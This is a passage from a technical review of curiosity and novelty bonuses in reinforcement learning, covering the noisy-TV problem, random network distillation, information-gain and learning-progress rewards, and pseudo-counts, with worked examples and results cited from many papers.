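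But fading helps only if the agent can do well without the bonus by the time it is gone. Sorg and colleagues point out that some agents do best if they never stop exploring. The agent that cannot see its food is one of them, because the worm keeps moving and more data doesn't give the model a memory. With a novelty bonus instead of the recency bonus, that agent's reward would gradually become the plain objective, with which it ate about two worms in 200,000 steps. A designer choosing between the two bonuses therefore has to judge whether the agent's limit is temporary or permanent.

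None of these signals depends directly on how far the agent can plan. Two agents with the same experience and model get the same bonus for the same action, even if one plans two steps ahead and the other eight. A designer who improves only the planner therefore has to find new weights, either by repeating the search or by adjusting them while the agent runs.

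## The noisy television and rewards for surprise

The penalty for model error in the Dark Room kept an agent away from places where it predicted badly. *Prediction-error curiosity* instead gives the agent more reward the worse it predicts what happens next. An agent usually predicts worst where it has little experience, so this reward draws it to unfamiliar places and fades as its model of them improves. But some things stay unpredictable no matter how long the agent watches. The usual example is a television showing random images, which can keep a curious agent watching indefinitely.

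### Turning surprise into a reward

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a *world model*, which predicts the next observation, and a controller, which chooses the actions. In the simplest version, the controller gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The model learns from each mistake, so the reward for returning to the same situation shrinks. The controller then turns to parts of the world that the model can't yet predict.

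Schmidhuber had proposed this version a year earlier, and the 1991 paper points out its weakness. In a world with some randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the model keeps making errors there without improving. To fix this, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of a world with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a white noise generator. An agent rewarded for improvement learns to open red boxes, while one rewarded for error has little reason to leave a blue box.

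In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues went back to rewarding prediction error because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure improvement. They tried instead to keep irrelevant noise out of the prediction. For example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict every pixel correctly. If its reward depends on doing so, it will keep being rewarded for watching the leaves, even though they don't affect anything it does.

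Their method starts by reducing each observation to a list of numbers, its *features*. A neural network learns to compute these through a side task: from the features of two successive observations, a second network has to work out which action the agent took between them. Anything the agent's actions change is useful for this. Drifting leaves are not, so the features have no reason to record them. A *forward model* then takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next observation. The error of that prediction is the reward:

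r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) stands for the features of the next observation and φ̂(s′) for the forecast. The formula squares the error in each feature, adds up the squares and scales the total by a constant, η. The agent adds the result to any task reward it receives.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional world based on the game Doom, where the only task reward came from finding a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms. When the agent started 350 steps from the vest by the best route, it never succeeded without curiosity or with curiosity about raw pixels. With curiosity about features, it achieved a perfect score in 66 percent of runs. The researchers then started the agent 270 steps away and replaced 40 percent of its view with white noise. It still scored perfectly with curiosity about features, but did much worse with curiosity about pixels, which had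 been enough at this distance without the noise.

### What remains after learning

A short calculation shows why the reward for a random event never disappears. Let *x* be one feature of the next observation, *m* its true average given the current situation and action, and *f* the model's forecast. The error *x* − *f* is the sum of *x* − *m* and *m* − *f*. After squaring and averaging, the cross term drops out, because *x* − *m* averages zero and *m* − *f* is fixed. This leaves

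E[(x − f)²] = E[(x − m)²] + (m − f)².

The term with *x* − *m*, the irreducible part, measures the spread of the outcomes themselves. It doesn't contain the forecast, so learning can't change it. The term with *m* − *f* measures the distance between the model's forecast and the best possible one, and learning can reduce it.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the model's own error into two parts. One part depends on which experiences the model happens to have had, and more data would remove it. The other is bias, which persists on average because the model cannot represent the true pattern. A curious agent should look for errors that more data would remove, but it observes only the total error.

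Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, state the same problem in terms of probability. They define the reward as −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Rare events, by the model's reckoning, therefore earn more. If the true probabilities are *P* and the model's are *Q*, the average reward is

−Σ P log Q = H(P) + D(P, Q).

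*H*(*P*) = −Σ *P* log *P* is the *entropy* of the transition, a standard measure of how uncertain its outcome is. *D*(*P*, *Q*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. With a perfect model, the average reward for a transition therefore equals its entropy. This is 0 bits for a door that always opens, 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and 4 bits for a television that jumps to one of 16 equally likely channels. Burda and colleagues used squared error in their experiments. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, this is a special case of the same reward, in which the model always predicts a bell curve of the same width.

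A numerical example shows how the ranking of two places can reverse. Suppose an agent can explore a corridor or watch a television. Everything in the corridor is predictable in principle, so all of its initial average error of 12 is reducible. The television starts with an average error of 5, of which 3 is noise. Each visit to a place halves the reducible part of its error.

| Earlier visits to the place | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the television |
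|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.002 |

An agent that always chooses the higher reward enters the corridor twice, earning 12 and then 6. The corridor is now worth 3, and the television, which the agent has not yet watched, is worth 5. The agent goes to the television and never returns, because the reward there stays above 3. If reaching the goal takes a third trip down the corridor, the agent does not reach it.

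The agent switches to the television sooner if its model learns faster. It would leave the corridor after one visit if each visit removed three quarters of the reducible error, but after nine if each removed only a tenth. The agent might still leave the television for an unexplored place with an error above 3. But a model that generalises well can already roughly predict what a new corridor will look like, so fewer places will start with an error that high.

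### A maze with a television in it

Burda and colleagues found no such trap in the games of their 2018 study, so they built one. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. With this reward alone, the agent did not reach the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. When it also received a curiosity bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

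The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, but with enough training, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently in some runs.

They tried two kinds of features, one of which Pathak and colleagues had developed to exclude noise. In the Doom experiment, these features had ignored the white noise because it changed at every step whatever the agent did, and so gave no clue to the agent's action. A television with a remote control does give a clue, because if the channel has changed, the agent probably pressed the button. The network computes the features of each image separately, so to detect a change it has to record something about what is on the screen before and after. The forward model must then predict that content, which is random. The training that removes leaves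 and static therefore favors features that record the channels.

Burda and colleagues make the general point that an agent that is the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. Leaving out everything on the screen would solve this problem, but the agent may need to know about things it cannot immediately affect.

By the earlier definition of failure, the curiosity reward did not clearly fail in this maze. An agent with only the task reward did not find the goal even without a television, so a curious agent that sometimes reached it did better. An experiment can show failure only if the agent can learn the task without the curiosity reward.

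### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the noise by giving the agent something else to predict. A neural network with fixed random weights, the *target*, converts the current observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to produce the same list, and its squared error is the agent's reward. The numbers have no meaning, but the predictor's error is smaller for observations like those it was trained on, so the error serves as a novelty bonus.

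The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the prediction involves no randomness, even if the image came from a television. The designer can also choose a target simple enough for the predictor to copy, so that errors don't arise because the predictor is too limited. To check that the remaining error tracks experience, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

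They compared this method with a reward for failing to predict the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many connected rooms, the agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two of them. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent close to the boundary couldn't tell whether one more step would take it into the next room. This uncertainty had the same effect as the noisy television.

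Mavor-Parker and colleagues found another natural trap in Bank Heist, a game in which a getaway car drives through mazes to reach banks. An agent with the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues, and no task reward, kept leaving and re-entering the maze, which moved the banks to random positions. It also dropped dynamite, which exploded at times it could not predict. As a result, it covered less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the noise from the reward, the agent explored more and scored less. Someone looking only at the score would therefore have missed the trap, and escaping it did not serve the designer's objective in this game.

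Random network distillation protects an agent from a television with a few channels, because each one becomes familiar, but it is less effective when the images never run out. Each new random image is unlike anything in the predictor's training, so the error stays high for lack of data, even though the prediction itself involves no chance. The random display in Viteri and colleagues' machine attracted its user in a similar way, through a bonus for rare observations. In versions of Mario and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with a photograph from a large collection. The action trapped agents that used random network distillation and agents that used Pathak and colleagues' features.

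*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) compared curious agents with one that had no curiosity reward, which the nine-room maze experiment did not do. The agents had to find a red box in a three-dimensional maze and could at any moment choose to look at a screen of fresh white noise. The agent without a curiosity reward averaged a return of about 0.85, where 1 means that it always found the box. The researchers reported that adding a random network distillation bonus lowered the return to roughly 0.7. It rose to about 0.9 when they also added a memory that made familiar kinds of surprise less rewarding.

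In the same study, whether a bonus helped also depended on how well the agent could do without one. In a grid world where the agent had to find a key and open a door, it scored 0 with the task reward alone and 0.48 with a bonus from random network distillation. In another, where it had to cross a field of lava, it scored 0.78 with the task reward alone and 0.25 with the bonus, though results varied widely between runs. Le and colleagues explain that the bonus attracted agents to places near the lava, which were hard to predict and often fatal. The study compared two different tasks rather than a weaker and a stronger agent on the same task, but the results fit the argument that a bonus is most useful to an agent that would make little progress without it.

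More recently, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how long agents spend with the noise. They used a square maze of four rooms, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other two rooms, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step. They compared random network distillation with a method that moves the agent towards places whose learned features resemble those of the goal. Places the agent has visited without finding the goal gradually lose this resemblance.

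The agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the agent using the rival method, and kept doing so after it found the goal. Yet the noise reduced its success rate only a little, by about 11 percent from 90 percent. The rival's success rate fell by about 8 percent from 98 percent.

Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into cells and counted how many each agent visited. With the noise, random network distillation covered 91 percent of the cells and the rival covered 36 percent. These figures exaggerate the difference in movement because the count treats different values of the random number as different cells. About two thirds of the 371 cells exist only for that reason, and an agent can add them to its count by standing still in the noisy room.

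### Whether a better model makes the trap worse

In the corridor and television example, the agent fell into the trap because its model improved, but a better model doesn't always make a curiosity reward less suitable. Burda and colleagues point out in the maze study that a poor learning algorithm, missing information or a model that is too simple can cause the same problem as true randomness.

Suppose the agent can also watch a second screen, whose images follow a complicated rule and give an error of 8 at first. A simple model cannot learn the rule, so the reward stays at 8, and the agent will prefer this screen to the television and, before long, to the corridor. A stronger model learns the rule, the reward falls to zero, and the agent leaves. It can then explore the rest of its world, unless there is a television, in which case it gets stuck there instead.

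Pathak and colleagues may have seen a mild case of this. The agent that predicted pixels did relatively badly when it started each attempt in one of 17 places with different wall textures. They suggest the variety made pixels harder to predict. The walls weren't random, so a better model could have learned to predict them.

Missing information can trap an agent in a similar way. If a television's next channel depends on the last two it showed, the next channel looks partly random to an agent that sees only the current one, but an agent that also remembers the previous one could predict it perfectly. The two identical squares of the Dark Room confused the foraging agent for the same reason. Better memory or sensors would remove such traps, but no upgrade would let an agent predict a truly random channel.

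As models improve, the traps that depend on the agent's weakness disappear, leaving only those that depend on chance. These also stand out more as the model's other errors shrink. A weak model makes large errors everywhere, so a little noise adds relatively little to the reward. An agent with a perfect model gets no reward from predictable events, so a coin toss is more rewarding than an unexplored building whose contents the model can already infer.

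How much this harms the designer depends on the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. In some of their game experiments, Burda and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01. At that weight, the television in the example gives the agent 0.03 per step once the agent knows it well. A goal with a reward of 1 that takes 50 steps to reach gives 0.02 per step, so an agent maximising its average reward would watch television. Halving the weight would make the agent pursue the goal instead, because the television would then give only 0.015 per step.

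Rescaling the curiosity reward, a common practice, can upset such a choice. Burda and colleagues kept the reward on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varied. If that variation shrinks as the model improves, the division magnifies the remaining noise.

These experiments compare different bonuses. They don't compare better and worse models with the same bonus and the same television, so the predicted reversal rests mainly on the mathematics. Some evidence suggests that a stronger learner can make better use of an unchanged curiosity reward when little in its world is random. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. When they increased the number of copies of the game it learned from at once from 128 to 2,048, the agent explored much more of the game and discovered 11 levels. Each update also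 used 16 times as much experience, so the test changed the amount of data as well as the quality of learning.

An agent's model can also learn its surroundings so well that little curiosity reward remains. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity alone, then put it in the third level. It covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but 97 after more curiosity-only training there. They explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and had become familiar with everything before it. With almost no reward, its behaviour slowly deteriorated.

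Random network distillation has a similar problem, because the predictor could in principle become an exact copy of the target, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues considered this objection and answered that ordinary training did not generalise that far in their test with handwritten digits. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) still lists the disappearance of the bonus over time as a serious drawback of the method. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the rate at which the bonus falls with repeated visits is not well defined, since it depends on how the network learns. A designer who replaces the predictor with a better one therefore can't easily tell in advance how long the bonus will last.

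### Whether people and animals turn away from noise

Schmidhuber (2010) claims that infants lose interest both in things they already understand and in things they don't understand at all. If so, people have some protection against noisy televisions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the brain chemical acetylcholine might signal how much of an animal's uncertainty is irreducible, which would help the animal turn away from noise. They propose a test in which a mouse runs along a virtual corridor with two reward zones, one that sends it to a fixed place and one that sends it to a random place. If they are right, acetylcholine should stay high in the random zone and fall in the other as the mouse learns. If acetylcholine signals reducible uncertainty instead, it should fall in both.

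## Curiosity rewards that shrink as the model improves

A reward for prediction error can trap an agent because learning removes only part of the error. Several research groups have therefore designed rewards that depend only on the part that learning can remove. Such a reward should draw an agent to things it can still learn and fall to zero once it has learned them, even if what it sees remains random.

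The agent can't tell the two parts apart from the size of its errors alone. Suppose it knows that one coin is fair and believes that another lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with both equally likely. It forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads for either coin, so with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its average squared error is 0.25 for both. It would soon learn the direction of the bias by tossing the second coin, but it would learn nothing by tossing the fair one. To prefer the biased coin, the agent needs a measure of how uncertain it is about each coin's chance of heads.

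### A bonus for planners that ignore their own learning

Sorg derived one such measure from a limit on planning. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each world it might be in. It revises these probabilities as it gains experience. An ideal planner would take its own future revisions into account. For example, it might toss the biased coin a few times to learn which side is likelier before betting. But the number of possible future beliefs is usually far too large for this kind of planning. Sorg used a simpler planner, which averages the worlds that are possible under its current beliefs and plans as if the average were the true world. This planner learns from every step but assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information.

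To compensate, Sorg added a bonus to the task reward:

bonus = β_R × σ_R + β_T × √(Σ σ_T²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the reward for an action, and σ_T is the standard deviation of its beliefs about the chance that the action leads to a given next state. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the designer chooses the weights β_R and β_T. Both deviations measure how much the candidate worlds differ, not how random each one is. The deviation for the chance of heads is 0 for the fair coin and 0.3 for the biased coin. Once the agent knows which side the biased coin favors, the deviation for that coin is also 0, although the tosses still vary.

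With large enough weights, the bonus outweighs any likely error in the averaged model, so the agent does not miss a good option by underestimating it. Sorg used this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's behaviour is within 4ε of the best possible in the true world on all but a limited number of steps. Up to a constant factor, that number is

Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

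C(s, a) is the number of times the agent must try action *a* in state *s* before its bonus becomes small, γ is the discount factor, and the designer chooses the tolerances ε and δ. If the agent knows its world is deterministic, one try of each action is enough. The proof assumes that the prior is correct and that experience in one place never increases the number of tries needed in another. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Kolter and Ng's bonus works faster, but their proof compares the agent with an ideal learner rather than with the best behaviour in the true world.

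Sorg tested the bonus in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which the agent searches a cave of 16 squares for a monster, finding it by smell and shooting it with a single arrow. Each square except the first has a 20 percent chance of hiding a deadly pit, and a breeze warns the agent when one is near. The designer's objective gives 1 point for killing the monster and subtracts 0.01 for other steps. With the best weight for each bonus, the agent averaged 0.508 points per game with the variance bonus, about 0.29 with bonuses based on counting visits, and 0.266 with no bonus.

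Even the best agent explored too much, sometimes locating more pits after it had found the monster. Its weight β_T was 0.24, and Sorg notes that the best weights are usually much smaller than those the theorem requires. The theorem's formula gives a weight of about 8,500 for a world with just five states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90 percent guarantee.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that the bonus can also rise for actions the agent has not yet tried. For example, if a breeze raises the agent's estimate of the chance of a pit in some square from 20 to 31 percent, the variance of that belief rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

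### Information gain and disagreement between models

*Information gain* is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which model of the world is right. The agent can estimate it before acting:

expected gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(each model's forecast)

H is entropy. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the right model. For the fair coin, both are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the biased coin, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, but each candidate model's forecast has an entropy of only 0.72 bits, so the gain from a toss is about 0.28 bits.

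Caron and colleagues proved that this reward falls to zero as data accumulate, and that the agent's estimates of long-run value then approach those for the task reward alone. They assume that the world follows a rule plus bell-curve noise, and that the agent's prior does not exclude the true rule. The decline can be slow. For one standard type of model, they give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where *n* is the number of observations, *d* the number of input dimensions and α the smoothness of the rule. If α = 1, halving this quantity takes 16 times as much data with two input dimensions and 1,024 times as much with eight. The rate applies to data the agent has not selected, so an agent that chooses its observations well may learn faster.

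Calculating the expected gain exactly usually takes too much computation, so many researchers use an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. Each network serves as a candidate model, and their disagreement approximates the expected gain. Where the environment is noisy but data is plentiful, the networks should all make the same uncertain prediction and so disagree little.

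Caron and colleagues tried this in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise that was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom. With disagreement as its bonus, an agent that planned by simulating 100 steps ahead solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. It succeeded in 8 when the bonus was the entropy of the forecast, which includes the noise.

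Here the agent had to plan well to benefit from the bonus in the time available, whereas Sorg's bonus made up for a weakness in planning. In a version with equal noise everywhere, agents that learned only from past experience got the lowest possible score with either bonus. In a set of mazes, planning without a bonus brought little improvement.

Disagreement can also disappear before the agent's ignorance does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical example that can be pictured as two rooms. All the training data are coin tosses from the first room. A hidden switch controls a lamp in the second room but has no effect on the coins. No number of tosses reveals whether the lamp is on, but one look into the second room does. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data the agent can gather.

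Young proves that when an ensemble's networks are trained to make the best possible forecast from any dataset, they come to agree completely even though the uncertainty remains. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold with no change in the true uncertainty. An agent rewarded for disagreement would then have no reason to look into the second room. For networks that fit a single dataset exactly, Young finds that disagreement depends instead on the size of their random starting weights.

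Larger models may further shrink curiosity rewards based on ensemble disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) examines ensembles whose members are collections of smaller models, such as forests of decision trees. The more trees each forest contained, the less the forests disagreed. If large neural networks behave like such collections, replacing small networks with large ones could weaken the curiosity reward even where the agent has learned nothing new.

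### Removing noise from prediction error

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a single network that forecasts both the next observation and the variance of its own error. For each number *x* in the observation, with forecast *f* and estimated variance *v*, training minimises

(x − f)² / (2v) + ½ log v.

A larger *v* reduces the first term but increases the second. The total is lowest on average when *v* equals the average squared error. The agent's reward is the error minus the estimated noise, averaged over all the numbers in the observation:

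r = (x − f)² − ηv

With η = 1, a familiar television gives an average reward of zero. The researchers set η to 2 for their experiments with Mario and Space Invaders. By the formula, a familiar television then gives an average reward of −v, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

Adding a television to grid worlds with four and six rooms hardly affected how widely this agent explored, while an agent rewarded for the full error visited far fewer places. But in Mario and Space Invaders without a television, random network distillation and the features of Pathak and colleagues worked better than subtracting noise from pixel errors.

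The estimate *v* adjusts to any persistent error, so if a model is too simple to learn some rule, the method treats the remaining error as noise. The network also estimates noise poorly in unfamiliar places, where it has seen too few outcomes. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the reward could become less reliable as the agent moves into new territory, which the reward is meant to encourage it to explore.

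*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding the agent for outcomes it cannot explain even in hindsight, which avoids estimating the noise. In the paper's example, a player who bets on six in a hidden dice roll and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. For someone who knows the rules, that fully explains the result.

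After each step, one network produces a summary *Z* of whatever was unpredictable about the outcome. Another network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier situation, the action and *Z*. The reward is

r = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of Z on the situation and action,

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, *Z* could simply copy the outcome, and the reward would vanish before the agent had learned anything. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a small enough λ, the reward is at least as large as a standard measure of the gap between the world and the agent's model. They also prove that it falls to zero when learning is complete, provided the networks are able to represent the true process.

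They added this method to a curiosity agent, BYOL-Explore, and tested the original and hindsight versions in a maze where doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. The original agent kept doing nothing, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without the noise. In a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the previous action at random, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms without any task reward, while the original made almost no progress.

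The two studies had opposite results in Bank Heist. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent scored lower after it escaped the trap, but the hindsight agent scored far higher than BYOL-Explore. The researchers started from different curiosity methods, so the results do not show how much escaping the trap affects the score.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Schmidhuber's original remedy was to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a practical version called Learning Progress Monitoring, citing evidence that people track their own progress when they explore.

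The agent has two networks. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The *error model* predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. At each step, the agent records the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error. At regular intervals it updates both networks, training the error model on recent records made before the update. The reward is the difference between the old error, as the error model estimates it, and the new one:

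r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

Here *o* and *a* are the current observation and action, *o′* is the next observation, *f* is the dynamics model, *g* is the error model, and MSE is the mean squared error.

In the earlier example of a corridor and a television, each visit to the corridor halves the error there, so this formula gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, per visit. The television's error falls from 5 to 4 to 3.5 and then levels off near 3, so the reward for watching it is 0.22, then 0.13, and eventually almost nothing. An agent rewarded for the error itself left the corridor after two visits, but an agent rewarded by this formula would stay.

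A drawback of the logarithm is that halving an error from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69. The reward stays the same as long as the error keeps falling by the same proportion, even if the improvement is too small to matter. In practice a network's error usually levels off, and the reward then goes to zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least IG/*c*, where IG is the information gain and *c* is a positive constant, and that each is zero when the other is. They make three main assumptions:

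- The noise in each observation is independent and follows the same bell curve.
- The log-probability of the data equals −*c* times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. This replaces the exact expression and makes the reward more stable.
- The updated model fits the data at least as well as the models the agent still considers plausible do on average.

For a zero reward to imply zero gain, models with different errors must also give the data different probabilities.

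Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem sets only a minimum, so a large reward can still accompany a small gain. The theorem also averages the old error over every model the agent considered possible before it saw the data, but the error model averages the recorded errors of one network, so the theorem applies only loosely to the actual program. They do show that some averaging is necessary, because comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information.

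Their first test used pairs of images of handwritten digits, with no agent choosing what to see. A zero was always followed by the same image, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' reward took about 400 steps, and until then an agent using it would have preferred the random pairs. But a reward for improvement also reaches zero when a model gets stuck, so the faster decline does not prove faster learning.

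Agents explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. The agent rewarded for learning progress reached 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph, more than any other agent in both conditions. Without noise, an agent rewarded for observations unlike its earlier ones did best, reaching 1,276 places. Averaged over all three conditions, the learning-progress agent visited 7.6 percent more places than the next best agent.

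In a version of Mountain Car, Hou and colleagues measured how many of 100 regions each agent visited. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random readings.

| Reward | Percent visited without noise | Percent visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
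| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Error in Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise hurt the learning-progress agent least, but two of the other agents explored more when there was no noise. The learning-progress agent's lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also small compared with the variation across its five runs. A designer who knows the environment has little noise might therefore do better with one of the other rewards.

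The researchers also tested Atari games in which standing still replaced the screen with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent got the best score in four of six comparisons. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and hardly changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that had done best in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent began scoring within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores. Its curiosity reward had been fading but rose sharply when the agent entered a new part of the game.

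### Whether a fading reward suits every capability level

These methods reduce the attraction of noise, but an agent can also waste time on things it can learn. In a maze with thousands of different pictures on its walls, an agent can make some learning progress almost everywhere, even if the pictures have nothing to do with the exit.

A reward for learning progress can distract a stronger learner more than a weaker one. In the earlier example of a screen whose images follow a complicated rule, a reward for prediction error trapped only the agent whose model was too weak to learn the rule. With a reward for learning progress, that agent soon leaves because its model doesn't improve, while the agent with the better model stays until it has learned the rule. If the designer only wants the agent to find the exit, the better model slows the agent down.

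*OMNI* (2023) tries to solve this by combining learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks people would find interesting. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that a task that helps a person learn may not help an artificial learner, and that human intuition is a poor guide to areas people have not explored. The language model's judgement may also fall behind an agent that keeps improving. *OMNI* suggests updating the language model with more human feedback, so people have to keep revising the reward.

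The variance bonus can also hurt an agent that plans better. Suppose a designer replaces Sorg's simple planner with the ideal one but keeps the bonus. With the plain objective, the ideal planner already gets the best average score its prior allows, so the bonus cannot raise that score, and will lower it if the agent takes risks for information it does not need. The bonus would eventually fade, but in Hunt the Wumpus the agent might fall into a pit first. Sorg did not run this test, but the result follows from the definition of an ideal planner.

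Viteri and colleagues give an example in which even a reward for changes in belief favours learning less. The agent does not know the values of four bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible worlds. It can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One of the rewards they study adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 worlds.

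If the agent sees all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by a total of 15/16, for a reward of 1.875. If it sees one bit, half of the probability moves from the worlds that bit rules out to those it keeps, for a reward of 1. Seeing three bits one at a time therefore gives a total reward of 3. Suppose the agent cannot change its mind after its first choice. A planner that looks one step ahead compares 1.875 with 1 and takes all four bits. A planner that looks two steps ahead compares 1.875 with 2 and takes the three single bits. If the designer needs the full four-bit code, the better planner fails to get it.

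Information gain avoids this problem because it is 4 for the four bits and 3 for the three, however the agent receives them. Viteri and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has nonzero prior probability, total expected information gain increases with every strict improvement in exploration. But all bits count equally, so if the designer needs only one of the four, an agent rewarded for information gain will still spend effort on the other three.

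## Novelty bonuses with far-sighted planners and in Atari games

A novelty bonus depends only on what the agent has already seen, and is larger for situations it has met less often. Unlike rewards for information gain or learning progress, it does not require the agent to estimate how much it can still learn. In the 2010s, novelty bonuses led game-playing agents to rewards that earlier agents had almost never found. But a planner can collect the bonuses without learning anything useful, and an agent that already finds the task reward easily may lose points by pursuing them.

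### Counting visits

An agent that acts at random explores slowly. If it steps left or right at random from the closed end of a corridor, it needs about 400 steps on average to get 20 squares away. Many game-playing agents are *epsilon-greedy*, meaning that they follow their value estimates except for an occasional random action, as the simulated fisher does. They explore only a little better, because their estimates can't guide them until they have found some reward.

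A count-based bonus gives the agent something to aim for. Strehl and Littman's version, from 2008, adds the bonus to the estimated value of each action:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + β / √N(s, a) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state *s*, R(s, a) is the average reward so far for action *a* in that state, γ is the discount factor, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and β is a weight the designer chooses. Because a state's value includes the bonuses the agent can reach from it, an unexplored room raises the value of every state on the way there. An agent that knows the corridor can then walk the 20 squares in 20 steps.

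The bonus uses a square root because an average of *N* noisy observations typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly matches how wrong the agent's estimate of the action might be.

Counting works in a small grid, but an agent playing a video game rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by inferring a count from a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each possible screen. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after one more sighting. The *pseudo-count* N̂ and the total n̂ are the numbers that make one more sighting add exactly one to each:

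ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1), so N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

The pseudo-count is higher when another sighting would change the model less. Suppose the model gives a certain screen a probability of 2 percent. If another sighting would raise this to 3 percent, the pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus is 0.72 times the weight. If the probability would rise only to 2.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07 times the weight.

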